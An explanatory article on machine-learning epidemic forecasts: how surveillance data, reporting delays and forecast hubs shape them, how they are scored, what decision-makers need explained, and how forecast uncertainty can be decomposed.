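# Explaining machine-learning forecasts in public health, and their uncertainty

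## What is a probabilistic epidemic forecast, and what can be explained about it?

A probabilistic epidemic forecast gives a probability distribution over a number that nobody knows yet, such as how many patients hospitals will admit with influenza next week. A point forecast gives a single figure, such as 1,000 admissions. A probabilistic forecast might instead give an 80% chance of between 800 and 1,200 admissions, a 10% chance of fewer and a 10% chance of more. Health agencies use such forecasts to track outbreaks and plan for the coming weeks.

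The models that produce epidemic forecasts differ widely. Some simulate infection moving through a population, some extend the pattern of past weeks, and some are neural networks, whose millions of fitted numbers no one can read as reasons for a forecast. Someone who has to act on a network's forecast may want to know why the predicted range is where it is and why it is so wide. These questions are vaguer than they sound, so it helps to start with where the numbers in the forecast come from.

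### From the clinic to the data file

Most European countries track influenza through a sample of patients, using sentinel networks of primary care doctors who report each week how many of their patients meet a case definition. According to Flu News Europe's *Surveillance description*, these networks cover at least 1–5% of a country's population. The two usual categories are influenza-like illness (ILI), which in the American definition means fever with a cough or sore throat and no known cause other than flu, and the broader acute respiratory infection (ARI). Both are defined by symptoms, so other viruses can raise the counts. *When in Doubt* (Kamarthi, Kong and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the American flu season of 2019/20, when the arrival of COVID-19 gave the ILI curve an unusual third peak.

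Hospital data are closer to what planners worry about. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* describes a United States project in which teams predict weekly hospital admissions with laboratory-confirmed influenza for the nation, the states, Washington D.C. and Puerto Rico. Germany tracks hospital stays for severe acute respiratory infection (SARI) through roughly 70 hospitals, which handle about 6% of the country's hospitalizations. The public health institute estimates the national figure by scaling up from this sample.

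Reports also arrive late. Wolffram, Bracher and Schienle (2026), in *Integrating nowcasts into an ensemble of data-driven forecasting models for SARI hospitalizations*, found that the first release of a German weekly count includes on average about 75% of the admissions it will eventually contain. Corrections become negligible after three weeks. This delay distorts the end of the curve, which is the part readers look at most. Suppose hospitals admit 900 patients in one week and 1,000 in the next. If the older count is already complete and the newer one has just come out at 75%, the published series falls from 900 to 750 even though admissions rose.

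Statisticians correct for this with a nowcast, an estimate of what the latest counts will become once the late reports are in. Wolffram and colleagues ran one nowcasting model centrally and fed its output into three forecasting models, one of them a neural network. The resulting forecasts were better than those made by discarding the newest data point, and only slightly worse than those made in a hypothetical setting without reporting delays. Revisions also complicate scoring, because the count used to judge a forecast depends on the version of the data. The German study used each count as it stood four weeks after its first release. The European hub described below uses the latest available version, according to its guide *Targets and Horizons* (2024).

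### What a hub publishes each week

The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) launched RespiCast in November 2023 to extend the COVID-19 forecasting hub it had started in March 2021. Independent teams submit forecasts of influenza-like illness (ILI), acute respiratory infection (ARI) and COVID-19 indicators for European countries, and the hub publishes them alongside an ensemble that combines them. *European Syndromic Indicators Forecasting Hub*, European Modelling Hubs' introduction for contributing teams, describes the winter schedule for ILI and ARI forecasts. New data generally appear on a Friday and cover the period up to the previous week. Teams have until the following Wednesday night to submit, and the forecasts go online on Thursday.

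Teams forecast one to four weeks ahead, but the hub counts those weeks from the last week with data, not from the day of publication. By Thursday, the "one week ahead" forecast covers a week that has already ended, and the "two weeks ahead" forecast covers the week in progress. Only the three- and four-week forecasts cover later weeks, so a hospital manager who reads "four weeks ahead" as a month's warning has about two weeks.

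Each forecast is a set of quantiles. The 0.9 quantile is the value that the outcome should fall below with 90% probability. RespiCast's *Submission Format* (2024) specifies 23 quantiles, from 0.01 to 0.99, in cases per 100,000 inhabitants. The middle one is the median, and the other 22 form 11 central prediction intervals. The 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles, for example, bound the 80% interval. A team forecasting one disease in one country over four weeks therefore submits 92 quantile values, in a file that does not record how the model produced them.

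The models listed by ECDC use different forecasting methods. Compartmental models divide a population into groups such as susceptible, infected and recovered, and calculate the flows between them. ARIMA models extrapolate from a series' recent values and errors. One ECDC model searches past data for periods that resemble the latest weeks and bases its forecast on what followed them. Several are neural networks, including Chronos-2, a general-purpose forecasting network that researchers at Amazon trained on real and synthetic time series from many fields.

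*Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) compared the neural network of that name with RespiCast's ensemble on data for influenza-like illness and acute respiratory infection (ARI) from 31 countries, in 67 successive test windows between October 2024 and January 2026. The network was competitive with the ensemble one week ahead and significantly better at longer horizons, most clearly for ARI. These are the developers' own results, and they cover less than two winters. The network contains no explicit description of pathogens or of how people mix, so there is no transmission rate to report as an explanation of its forecasts.

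### Forecasts and scenarios

Agencies also publish scenario projections, whose ranges look much like forecasts on a chart. These projections describe what would happen under stated assumptions, for instance that half of older people accept a vaccine and that no new variant appears. Wolffram and colleagues distinguish the two by whether they depend on such assumptions. A short-term forecast is an unconditional claim about what will be recorded, and it is feasible only over short periods. A scenario projection can extend much further ahead, but it applies only if its assumptions hold.

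ECDC runs separate hubs for forecasts (RespiCast) and scenarios (RespiCompass). The scenarios are meant to inform policymakers about the possible effect of interventions. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) released an outlook for the 2024–25 respiratory season in August 2024, which belongs with the scenarios. CDC's *2024-2025 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* notes that the agency intended the outlook to offer potential scenarios, and concludes that these gave decision-makers useful ranges.

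A scenario is partly explained by the assumptions its modelers have to state, and readers can reject the result by rejecting one of them. When a scenario misses, the assumed conditions may not have occurred, but a forecast that misses cannot be excused on those grounds. A forecast also comes without a list of assumptions for readers to inspect, or at least without one that a neural network's developers could write down in full.

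### Calibration, sharpness and the interval score

A single outcome cannot show whether an 80% interval was a good one, because the count should land outside a good interval one time in five. Over many forecasts, one can check calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. The simplest check is coverage, the share of intervals that contained the observed value. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2025), a preprint covering 26 countries and two winters, found the ensemble's intervals reliable on the whole but somewhat too narrow, particularly in certain countries. In the German study, the 95% intervals for total admissions mostly contained between 90% and 95% of the outcomes. For separate age groups, the coverage of some individual models fell to around 80%.

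Calibration alone is easy to achieve, however. A forecaster could issue the spread of all past Januaries as the forecast every January and be well calibrated in the long run, while telling a hospital nothing about this year. AHospital therefore also needs the second quality, sharpness, which is how narrow the forecast is. Sharpness depends only on the forecast, so it can be measured before the outcome is known. The German models' good coverage came partly from wide intervals around the peak weeks, and the models still had trouble with the season's unusual double peak.

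The interval score puts both qualities into one number. Take a central interval with lower end l and upper end u, and write α for the probability that it leaves outside, so that an 80% interval has α = 0.2. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, give the score for an outcome y as

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance by which y falls outside the interval)

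The last term is zero if y falls inside the interval, and lower scores are better. Suppose the 80% interval runs from 800 to 1,200 admissions and the outcome is 1,300. The width is 400, the outcome is 100 above the upper limit, and 2/α is 10, so the score is 400 + 10 × 100 = 1,400. A team that had given a wider interval, from 700 to 1,350, would have scored 650, which is just its width. If the outcome had been 1,100, both intervals would have contained it, and the narrower one would have scored better, with 400 against 650.

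The factor 2/α ensures that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the quantiles they believe in. Statisticians call such a score proper. For an 80% interval, the factor is 10. Raising the upper end by one admission adds 1 to the width and reduces the penalty for a miss by 10 whenever the outcome lies above the interval. These effects balance when the probability of an outcome above the interval is exactly 10%, so the best upper end is the 0.9 quantile. A 95% interval claims a higher chance of containing the outcome, so its misses carry a larger penalty, with a factor of 40.

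Forecast hubs combine the scores of all the intervals into a weighted interval score. This multiplies each interval's score by α/2, adds half the absolute error of the median, and divides the total by the number of intervals plus one half. With a median of 1,000 and only the 80% interval above, the outcome of 1,300 gives (0.5 × 300 + 0.1 × 1,400) / 1.5, or about 193. The unit is admissions, as with an ordinary forecast error. The score can also be split into parts for width, overprediction and underprediction, which show how a forecast went wrong once the outcome is known, but not why.

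Every score used to compare forecasts reflects an assumption about what users need. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts with means of 60 and 80 when the outcome is 190. The lower forecast does better on the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability a forecast gave to the exact outcome, because it is more spread out and has heavier tails. The higher forecast does better on the weighted interval score, 87.8 against 103.9 (lower is better), because it came closer. If these were forecasts of hospital beds needed, a manager who prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 128 beds under the higher forecast and 118 under the lower. Both fall far short, but ten more beds would help, and Bracher and colleagues suggest that distance from the outcome ought to count for decisions of this sort.

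### Three things that "why" can be about

An official who asks why a forecast looks the way it does may want to know what the model computed, what is happening in the epidemic, or why she should rely on the forecast. A correct answer to one of these questions may not answer the others, as the late hospital reports show.

In the earlier series, 900 admissions were followed by a provisional 750 that will later be revised to 1,000. Suppose a neural network without a nowcast predicts a median of 650 for the coming week, with an 80% interval from 550 to 750. When an analyst replaces 750 with 1,000 and runs the network again, the median rises to 1,080, which shows that the forecast depends heavily on the latest count. This accurately describes the computation, but it doesn't show whether fewer people are falling ill. An epidemiologist who knows the reporting system can explain that infections are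 still rising and that the count dropped because paperwork was late. The network has no representation of paperwork, so this explanation applies to the epidemic and not to the network's computation.

Neither of them has yet shown how far the hospital should trust the interval from 550 to 750. To judge that, the hospital needs the network's record. If the network's 80% intervals had contained the completed count only 40% of the time in past weeks of rising admissions, that would be reason enough to set the forecast aside, even if nobody knew why the intervals were failing. But the developers could not work out what to repair from the record alone.

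The same gap appears with real models. Chronos-2's test results give some grounds for relying on its forecasts, but without an account of transmission. A compartmental model provides that account and may still forecast badly. ECDC also cautions on RespiCast's pages that the forecasts reflect reported data and not necessarily the underlying disease activity. This applies to every model there, so even a complete explanation of why a model predicts more ILI consultations in Italy would be about only the consultations that doctors report.

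### Faithful and plausible explanations

The standard terms for judging explanations of what a model computed come from research on language software. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece that surveys how researchers evaluate explanations, distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning by which the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either quality without the other, so people may be convinced by one that misrepresents the model's reasoning.

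Someone might explain the low forecast of 650 by pointing to the school holidays, which reduce contact between children. Many epidemiologists would find this plausible, but it is unfaithful if the network never received any information about holidays. The explanation that the forecast depends on the latest count is less interesting but faithful, and the analyst established it in the right way, by changing the input and watching the output. The holiday explanation is more dangerous, because it gives the official a reason to believe in a decline that isn't happening. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

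Asking users does not show whether an explanation is faithful to how a model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that explains its answers by highlighting words in a text. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with this system, because the nicer-looking explanations go with the correct answers, yet by design none of the explanations reflects how the system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement measures plausibility and should not be used to test faithfulness. They are equally wary of claims that a model is interpretable by construction, which they think need checking like any other claim.

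They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, though, and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or range of inputs. An explanation simplifies, so it will depart somewhere from what the model did, and a critic who looks for a counter-example will usually find one. For a forecast, one could ask whether an explanation holds in the weeks around a peak, when decisions are most pressing, even if it fails in the off-season.

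### Embeddings, attention weights and learned graphs

Explanations of neural forecasts often use quantities that the network calculates before it produces its output. Three that need introducing all appear in EpiFNP, a flu model that Kamarthi and colleagues built to forecast ILI in the United States.

An embedding is a list of numbers that a network uses to represent an input. EpiFNP turns a season's weekly counts into an embedding, which can be pictured as a point in a space with many dimensions. The network treats two seasons as similar if their points are close together. Training adjusts the numbers to improve the forecasts, and nobody assigns them individual meanings. Each number in EpiFNP's embedding is uncertain, so the network gives a mean and a variance for it instead of one fixed value.

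An attention weight is the share that a network gives to one item when it averages over several. Before producing its embedding, EpiFNP calculates an internal summary for each week of the season so far, then takes a weighted average of these summaries. With three weeks, the weights might be 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. They always sum to one, and the network recalculates them for every input. Kamarthi and colleagues chose this design because recent counts are later revised, and a network that used only its summary at the most recent week would depend too heavily on them. Chronos-2 also uses attention, both between periods within one series and between related series, such as the ILI curves of different countries.

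A learned graph is a set of weighted links that the model infers. EpiFNP links past seasons to the current one and weights each link as exp(−γd²), where d is the distance between the two seasons' embeddings and γ is a positive constant. If γ is 1, a past season at distance 0.5 gets a weight of 0.78 and one at distance 2 gets a weight of 0.02. The model then draws each link at random, using its weight as the probability, so the nearer season would be linked in about 78 of 100 draws and the farther one in about two. Other models link regions or data signals, and they too can learn the links in training instead of taking them from a map or travel records.

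## What do public-health decision-makers need an explanation for?

Developers can offer embeddings, attention weights and learned graphs as explanations of a neural forecast. Surveys and interviews suggest that the people who act on forecasts mostly want other things, and that what they want depends on the decision they face.

### Who uses forecasts, and for what

A hospital's capacity manager uses forecasts to decide how many beds to keep free and how many nurses to put on the rota. A health department uses them to time its vaccination clinics and to choose when to warn doctors and the public. A minister's adviser may have to recommend for or against closing schools. Members of the public use forecasts too, for instance to decide whether to visit an elderly relative in January.

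How far ahead a forecast extends limits which of these decisions it can support. *Infectious disease forecasting to support public health*, a study of malaria and diarrhoeal diseases in Mozambique, recommends forecasts 2 and 4 weeks ahead for immediate steps, such as allocating resources and planning health care capacity. Forecasts 8 and 16 weeks ahead were less reliable, and the study suggests using them for strategic planning, such as preparing for a seasonal peak.

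Christen, Ombajo and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers*, asked people involved in COVID-19 policy how they had used forecasts. They enrolled 143 people from 46 countries in an online survey and interviewed 13 people. In Malawi, forecasts guided the choice of sites for treatment centres. In Madagascar, officials used daily forecasts to decide where to station ambulances. An Icelandic official said that epidemic curves from a university team had helped justify a rapid expansion of intensive care.

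Of the 123 people who answered a question about what forecasters had communicated to them, 80 named the projected impact of interventions, 79 the epidemic peak and 76 the prevalence. The impact of interventions is a subject for scenario projections, so some requests for "explanation" may be requests for scenario projections instead.

Many decisions were also yes-or-no choices. One policymaker told the interviewers that deciding whether to order more tests or sign off vaccines mattered more than interpreting detailed point estimates. The Icelandic official said decision-makers wanted to know whether things would be twice as bad, half as bad or about the same.

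### The questions they put to a forecast

Christen and colleagues asked what had given respondents confidence in a forecast. Three answers ranked high in at least some groups of countries:

| What gave confidence | High income (25 people) | Upper-middle (12) | Lower-middle (35) | Low income (13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing the modellers' earlier work | 76% | 75% | 63% | 62% |
| Talking directly with the modellers | 68% | 92% | 54% | 46% |
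| An explicit presentation of uncertainty | 72% | 83% | 34% | 23% |

Two of the three are about the people who made the forecast. The groups are small, and the researchers recruited partly through modelling networks, whose members may value contact with modellers more than other officials do. Even so, an explanation that a modelling network publishes with its forecast cannot replace a modeller who answers follow-up questions. Some respondents also needed help with basic modelling methods. Thirteen of 50 in lower-middle-income countries and 4 of 19 in low-income countries said they did not fully understand the methods, compared with 1 of 33 in high-income countries.

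*Data generation and modeling during COVID-19* (Nixon, Truelove and Gardner, 2026) reports a fall 2023 survey of 112 data collectors, modellers and users of their tools in the United States. Users rated forecasts as very useful, but both users and builders named data quality as one of their most serious problems. Users therefore have good reason to ask what data a forecast is based on, and the answer has to cover their own jurisdiction. The paper cites a 2024 report by the Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists, in which 43% of states and territories said that models were not relevant to their jurisdiction or did not represent it.

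*Assessing Public Health Capacity for Infectious Disease Modeling* (Crouch, Allen and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain that figure. The researchers interviewed 23 staff of nine state and local health departments in Montana, Utah and Washington. A small county has too few cases for a stable forecast, so modellers pool its data with other counties' data, and the resulting forecast may not apply there. An epidemiologist in that county would want to know how much its own counts affected the forecast. Some of these counts still arrived by fax, so she would also want to know which weeks had complete counts.

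Users will also ask why a forecast has changed since last week. An analyst can answer this without understanding the network's internal numbers. The first step is to compare forecasts for the same calendar week, so last week's "two weeks ahead" is set against this week's "one week ahead". Suppose the median for that week has risen from 1,000 admissions to 1,150. The analyst can run the unchanged model on last week's data with only the late corrections added, and get 1,080. Adding the newest week's data then brings it to 1,150. When the changes are made in this order, 80 of the extra admissions come from corrections to old counts and 70 from new information. If the developers also retrained the model during the week, the analyst needs another run to separate that effect.

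It is hard to say what would make a forecast wrong. In *Toward AI foundation models for epidemics*, Lau, Metcalf and colleagues (2026) point out that falling case counts can reflect less transmission, the season, a change in who gets tested, or a combination of these. They also warn that models with a good record on past data can give wrong forecasts with high confidence when conditions change. A compartmental modeller can list assumptions to watch. A neural network's developers can at least name the changes they know could make its forecast wrong, such as a new rule on testing, and show how the forecast responds when they simulate one in the input.

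Lastly, a user needs to know how well the model has performed in similar conditions, which an average over all places and weeks may hide. A manager facing a January peak should see how accurate past forecasts of peaks were, at the same horizon and for hospitals or regions like hers. Christen and colleagues report that 60% of their respondents in lower-middle-income countries said the record of earlier forecasts had given them confidence.

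### Deciding whether to open a ward

A forecast is easier to judge once someone ties it to an action. *Epidemiological versus meteorological forecasts* (Coughlan de Perez, Stephens and colleagues, 2021) describes how weather services have moved from predicting the weather to predicting its effects, so that people can act early. For a hospital, predicting 70 influenza patients is like predicting 10 mm of rain, and predicting that there will be too few beds for them is like predicting a flood.

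Suppose opening an extra ward costs 1 unit, an overload without it costs 5, and the ward would prevent that entire loss. If the probability of overload is p, keeping the ward closed costs 5p on average, while opening it always costs 1. The two are equal when p is 1/5, so a manager who wants the lowest average cost should open the ward when the probability of overload exceeds 20%. If the ward could prevent only 4 of the 5 units of loss, the threshold would rise to 1/4, or 25%.

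If overload means more than 60 influenza patients, its probability exceeds 20% when the forecast's 0.8 quantile, the upper end of the 60% interval, is above 60. The manager can decide from this quantile without looking at the median. Other users of the same forecast would need different quantiles. A health department that can issue a warning at a cost of 1, and expects it to prevent a loss of 50, should act once the probability reaches 2%, so it needs the 0.98 quantile.

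Suppose a network gives a 12% probability of overload. Keeping the ward closed has an expected cost of 0.6, so the manager leaves it closed. An analyst then explains that the network treated an incomplete count as final, and that a run with the corrected count gives 35%, which changes the decision. The forecast's record could also change it. If overload followed in 30% of the past weeks in which the network gave a probability of about 12%, the manager should plan for a probability of about 30% and open the ward.

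A ranking of inputs usually doesn't change the decision. A hospital manager might learn that recent admissions contributed most to the forecast and temperature came second, but the probability is still 12%. The ranking would matter if it revealed a fault, such as the model relying heavily on a clinic that stopped reporting in December, but a developer is better able than the manager to notice that.

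Lau and colleagues argue that officials also need an explanation of the epidemic itself, because the right intervention depends on whether rising incidence comes from waning immunity, changed behaviour or a new variant. If the 12% is right, knowing the cause gives the manager no reason to open this particular ward. But it might lead a health department to order booster vaccinations if immunity is waning, or the hospital to prepare paediatric beds instead if a new variant mainly affects children.

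Explaining why the forecast is uncertain can help the manager choose when to decide. If she had to decide now, a probability of 30% would justify opening the ward, at a cost of 1. But suppose an analyst tells her that most of the uncertainty comes from late reports due on Friday, which are equally likely to lower the probability to 4% or raise it to 56%. If the ward can still open in time on Friday, she should wait. At 4% she would keep it closed, at an expected cost of 0.2, and at 56% she would open it at a cost of 1, so the expected cost of waiting is 0.6. If the uncertainty came instead from how people will mix over the following two weeks, Friday's reports would not resolve it, and waiting would gain her little.

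An explanation matters most when the forecast probability is near the threshold for opening the ward. If the forecast is 70% and the threshold is 20%, an explanation would have to lower the decision-maker's estimate by 50 percentage points before the ward should stay closed.

### What readers take from a chart

Managers usually see forecasts as charts, and few receive the probability they need as a number. *Mapping the Landscape of COVID-19 Crisis Visualizations* (2021) examined 48 forecast charts that conveyed uncertainty. Of these, 29 showed prediction intervals, 14 compared models or scenarios, and 5 included an explanation in words.

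In *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter*, Zou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what readers infer from an interval. In the first of two preregistered experiments, they analysed answers from 440 American adults about temperature projections from climate models. Each participant saw 22 separate lines, a selection of 9, or a median line with one or two shaded bands, then picked the picture that best matched how the projections were spread. When the projections were spread evenly, the probability of a correct answer was 64 percentage points higher with 22 lines than with two bands (95% credible interval 43 to 81). People who saw bands were more likely to assume a bell curve and tended to perceive a narrower range of plausible outcomes.

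The participants were not health officials, and the charts were not about disease, but an influenza ensemble can have the same problem. Suppose half its models assume the peak has passed and predict about 40 patients, while the other half predict about 80. A chart might show this as a 95% band from 35 to 85. A reader who pictures a bell curve inside that band would put the chance of more than 75 patients at about 12%, even though half the models predict more than 75. If the limit is 75 patients and a manager opens the ward only when the chance of exceeding it is at least 20%, the manager would wrongly leave the ward closed. A useful explanation here is a single sentence about the two groups of models and their disagreement over whether the peak has passed.

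Showing every model's forecast can make people's own predictions less accurate. *Striking a Balance* (2024) reports two experiments, with 695 and 389 participants, that used real forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in the United States without naming the disease. Participants clicked on a chart to mark how many deaths they expected in four weeks, and the researchers measured the distance from the actual outcome in pixels. In the first experiment, the average error was about 93 pixels when the chart showed all the forecasts. It was about 15 pixels smaller when the chart showed only eight, which the researchers chose by grouping the forecasts by their final value and taking one from each group. In the second experiment, the improvement was about 10 pixels and only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

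The scale of a chart can matter as well as the forecasts on it. In *Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions*, Padilla, Hosseinpour and colleagues (2022) showed 2,549 people the same mortality data in 34 kinds of chart. Charts of cumulative deaths consistently raised people's sense of risk. A cumulative total can't fall, even when weekly deaths do, so an agency that uses one to explain a forecast to the public may alarm people even as the situation improves.

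### More trust, or better-placed trust

Developers and researchers often promote explanations as a way to raise trust. In an opinion piece, *Integrating explainable AI and One Health*, Cao, Lancaster and colleagues (2026) claim that transparent and explainable models are more likely to foster trust, citing work on decision support in health and the public sector. Their table of infectious-disease examples lists the accuracy of models and the insights from explanations, but no measurements of how users responded. According to the table, explanations in a malaria study foster trust because they mimic clinical reasoning. Mimicking clinical reasoning is close to the definition of a plausible explanation, but it doesn't show whether the explanations were faithful.

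Some forecasting tools already build on this idea. *Meeting Global Health Needs via Infectious Disease Forecasting* (Charles, 2025) presents a dashboard for six animal-borne diseases in eight countries, with models trained on an average of 2,326 input features. Besides forecasts and 95% intervals, the dashboard shows which inputs mattered most, using Shapley values (each input's average contribution over all the orders in which the inputs could be added). The paper describes interpretability as essential for operational decisions. The dashboard gives users more information than a forecast alone, but they may not make better decisions with it, since the ward example suggests that a ranking of inputs may often make no difference to the decision.

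Experiments on charts suggest caution in using trust as a measure of success. In the first experiment of *Striking a Balance*, the violin plot, which summarizes each week's forecasts as a smooth shape, had the highest average ranking for trust, and the chart showing every forecast had the lowest. Yet people who saw violin plots gave ranges that contained the actual outcome less often.

The second experiment included a chart that merged similar forecasts into a web of paths. People who saw this chart gave ranges that contained the outcome more often than people who saw every forecast did, partly because their ranges were wider. They also rated their chart about a third of a point lower for both trustworthiness and accuracy, on a seven-point scale. Most differences in trust in the two experiments were too small to distinguish from chance, so it is safest to conclude that trust ratings were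 a weak guide to how well a chart worked.

Complex charts can also lower trust and lead people to judge more by feeling than by reasoning, according to *Vistrust* (2023), a large online study that used charts about COVID-19 and crop disease. These studies varied the charts and not the explanations of a model, so they don't show how much explaining attention weights would raise an official's trust. They do show that trust can change without any change in the forecast's accuracy.

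Suppose the network gives a 12% probability of overload when the true probability is 30%. A manager persuaded by a good-looking explanation keeps the ward closed, at an expected cost of 1.5. A colleague who distrusts the network opens it, at a cost of 1. If the true probability is 12%, the colleague does worse, because keeping the ward closed has an expected cost of only 0.6. An explanation is useful if it leads people to rely on the accurate forecast and doubt the inaccurate one. An experiment that shows people only good forecasts can't test for this, because any increase in trust will look like an improvement.

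Crouch and colleagues interviewed an informatics specialist at a state health department who thought that policymakers mistrusted forecasts mainly because they were unfamiliar with them. The specialist also thought this mistrust was justified, because COVID-19 forecasts were "still not very good". A clear explanation of how the models work would make the forecasts more familiar but no more accurate, so officials would trust them more without having a better reason to.

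### What official documents ask for

EPIFORGE, a reporting checklist for research on epidemic forecasts, addresses questions close to those officials ask. As Coughlan de Perez and colleagues note, it requires researchers to comment on what their results imply for public health action. It also covers data sources, comparison with a benchmark, and a non-technical interpretation of the uncertainty. But it is a guideline for publications, so a team can satisfy it once in a journal article and then issue weekly forecasts without explaining what has changed.

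One of the six principles in the World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on the ethics and governance of AI for health covers transparency and explainability. It says developers should make their systems explainable as far as possible, in a form that suits the people who receive the explanation. A hospital manager and a statistician could therefore need different explanations of the same forecast, but the principle does not specify what either explanation should contain.

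The US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages dams in the western states, sponsored a contest to forecast seasonal water supply, with entries judged partly on explainability. In a forum post titled *Clarification about the explainability components of the project*, a contestant asked whether this meant extracting the importance of each input, choosing a model that is easy to explain, or doing something else that decision-makers care about. The contestant also asked whether the judges would be decision-makers or engineers who had built similar models. This matters because an engineer might reward a ranking of inputs that wouldn't help someone operating a dam.

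European law includes a right to an explanation, but it is unlikely to apply to a population forecast. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions about a person that an organization bases on output from an AI system the act lists as high-risk. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organization to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

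A forecast of next month's influenza admissions in a region is not a decision about a particular person, and neither is a manager's choice to keep a ward closed because of it. On the article's wording, a patient who waits longer as a result could not demand an explanation of the forecast. If the hospital used an AI system to triage emergency patients, which the act lists as a high-risk use, a patient could ask about the triage decision. Even then, the law would not require the hospital to explain the regional forecast unless the forecast had been a main element of that decision. For now, the reasons to explain population forecasts are mostly practical.

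### Criteria for a useful explanation

The evidence from users, the chart experiments and the ward example suggest six tests for an explanation of an epidemic forecast:

1. It could change what a named user does, by moving a probability across that user's threshold, by showing that it pays to wait, or by pointing to a different action.
2. It accounts for the change since the previous forecast of the same week, and separates new data from corrections and from changes to the model.
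3. It identifies the data behind the forecast, including how complete the latest counts are and how much of the data comes from the user's own area.
4. It comes with the model's record at the same horizon and in similar conditions, and names known circumstances in which the model fails.
5. It is faithful to the model, and keeps what the model computed apart from what is happening in the epidemic.
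6. Its intended readers make better estimates or decisions with it, including when the forecast is bad. Higher ratings for trust are not enough.

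## How can the uncertainty of a forecast be explained?

An 80% interval from 800 to 1,200 hospital admissions looks the same on a chart whether it is wide because of late reports, a possible new variant or disagreement between models. A hospital manager can therefore sensibly wait for Friday's reports only if someone has told her that late reports are the main reason for the width.

### Six sources of spread

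Chance accounts for part of the width of any forecast range. If hospital admissions occur independently, the standard deviation of their count is the square root of the expected count. A forecast of 1,000 admissions for a state will typically be off by about 32, or 3%, and a forecast of 10 for a county by about 3, or 32%. Real counts vary more than this because infections come in clusters. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Relative to a simple baseline, most teams did worse in small counties than in large ones, and the researchers think the likely reason is that chance affects small counts more.

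Forecasts are also uncertain about the present, because counts are revised after they are first published. If the first release of a weekly count usually contains 65% to 85% of the eventual total, a published figure of 750 admissions could mean an eventual total of about 880 to 1,150. The forecast has to start somewhere in that range.

Modellers also have to estimate unknown parameters, such as the growth rate. If hospitals admit 1,000 people this week and admissions grow by between 5% and 25% a week, weekly admissions four weeks later will be between about 1,220 and 2,440. Even a small uncertainty in the growth rate compounds each week, which is one reason why forecasts further ahead have wider ranges.

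Different models may disagree even when they use the same data. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia’s pandemic response* describes how a single model produced an extremely broad forecast range for the state of Victoria on 15 March 2022. The forecasters had judged this model highly uncertain but consistent with the data, so they kept it in the ensemble that week.

People may also change their behaviour during the weeks a forecast covers, for instance by staying at home when they hear that hospitals are full. Only three of the 26 models Lopez and colleagues evaluated assumed that behaviour would change in this period.

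Lastly, conditions may be unlike anything in the model's data, as when a new variant appears or a government changes its testing rules. EpiFNP's links to past seasons can show when few of those seasons resemble the current one. But Le, Chang and colleagues note in *Challenges in ensemble infectious disease modelling* that many models do not or cannot account for new variants, policy changes or major events.

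A forecast range includes only the sources of uncertainty that the model represents. If a model holds behaviour fixed, the possibility that people will stay at home does not widen the range, and analysing the range's width will not reveal it.

### Splitting the variance

When several models contribute to a forecast, the law of total variance separates the disagreement between them from the uncertainty within each. Write Y for next week's admissions and M for a model picked at random from the set. Then

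Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | M)] + Var(E[Y | M])

The first term is the average of the models' own variances, and the second is the variance of their means.

Suppose three equally weighted models predict means of 900, 1,000 and 1,100 admissions, each with a standard deviation of 50. The variance within each model is 50², or 2,500. The means differ from their average by −100, 0 and 100, so the variance between models is (10,000 + 0 + 10,000) / 3, or about 6,667. The total variance is about 9,167, and 73% of it comes from disagreement between the models. In this case, an analyst should find out what the models disagree about before refining any one of them.

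The calculation assumes that the ensemble mixes the three distributions. The US hub instead took the median of the models' values at each quantile. If these three forecasts are bell-shaped, this reproduces the middle model's forecast. The published 80% interval is then 128 admissions wide instead of about 254, because it leaves out the disagreement between the models.

M can also represent something other than a model, such as last week's completed count. The second term is then the variance that an analyst can expect the late reports to remove.

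### Why the reducible share is disputed

Researchers call uncertainty epistemic if more data or a better model would reduce it, and aleatoric if it comes from the process that generates the data and cannot be reduced (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026, *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*). The boundary between the two depends on the modeller's choices, so the 73% in the example cannot simply be called epistemic and the other 27% aleatoric.

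One source of uncertainty is the choice of inputs. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) describes a lung cancer screening model that was highly uncertain about one patient. The paper's method traced 0.48 of the total uncertainty score of 0.916 to the input recording whether he smoked. An oncologist commented that a yes or no was insufficient and that doctors would need to know how much he smoked. This uncertainty is irreducible for a model that receives only the yes or no, but asking the patient how much he smoked and adding the answer as an input might remove much of it.

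What counts as noise also changes over time. Hospital reports that are missing on Wednesday are noise in that day's forecast, but their figures are known by Friday. Similarly, nobody can predict from case counts whether a government will close schools, but the minister's staff may already know.

Disagreement between models is also an unreliable measure of ignorance. If all three teams made the same assumption about vaccine uptake, their means might converge on 1,000. The disagreement term would then fall to zero, even though nobody had learned anything more about uptake.

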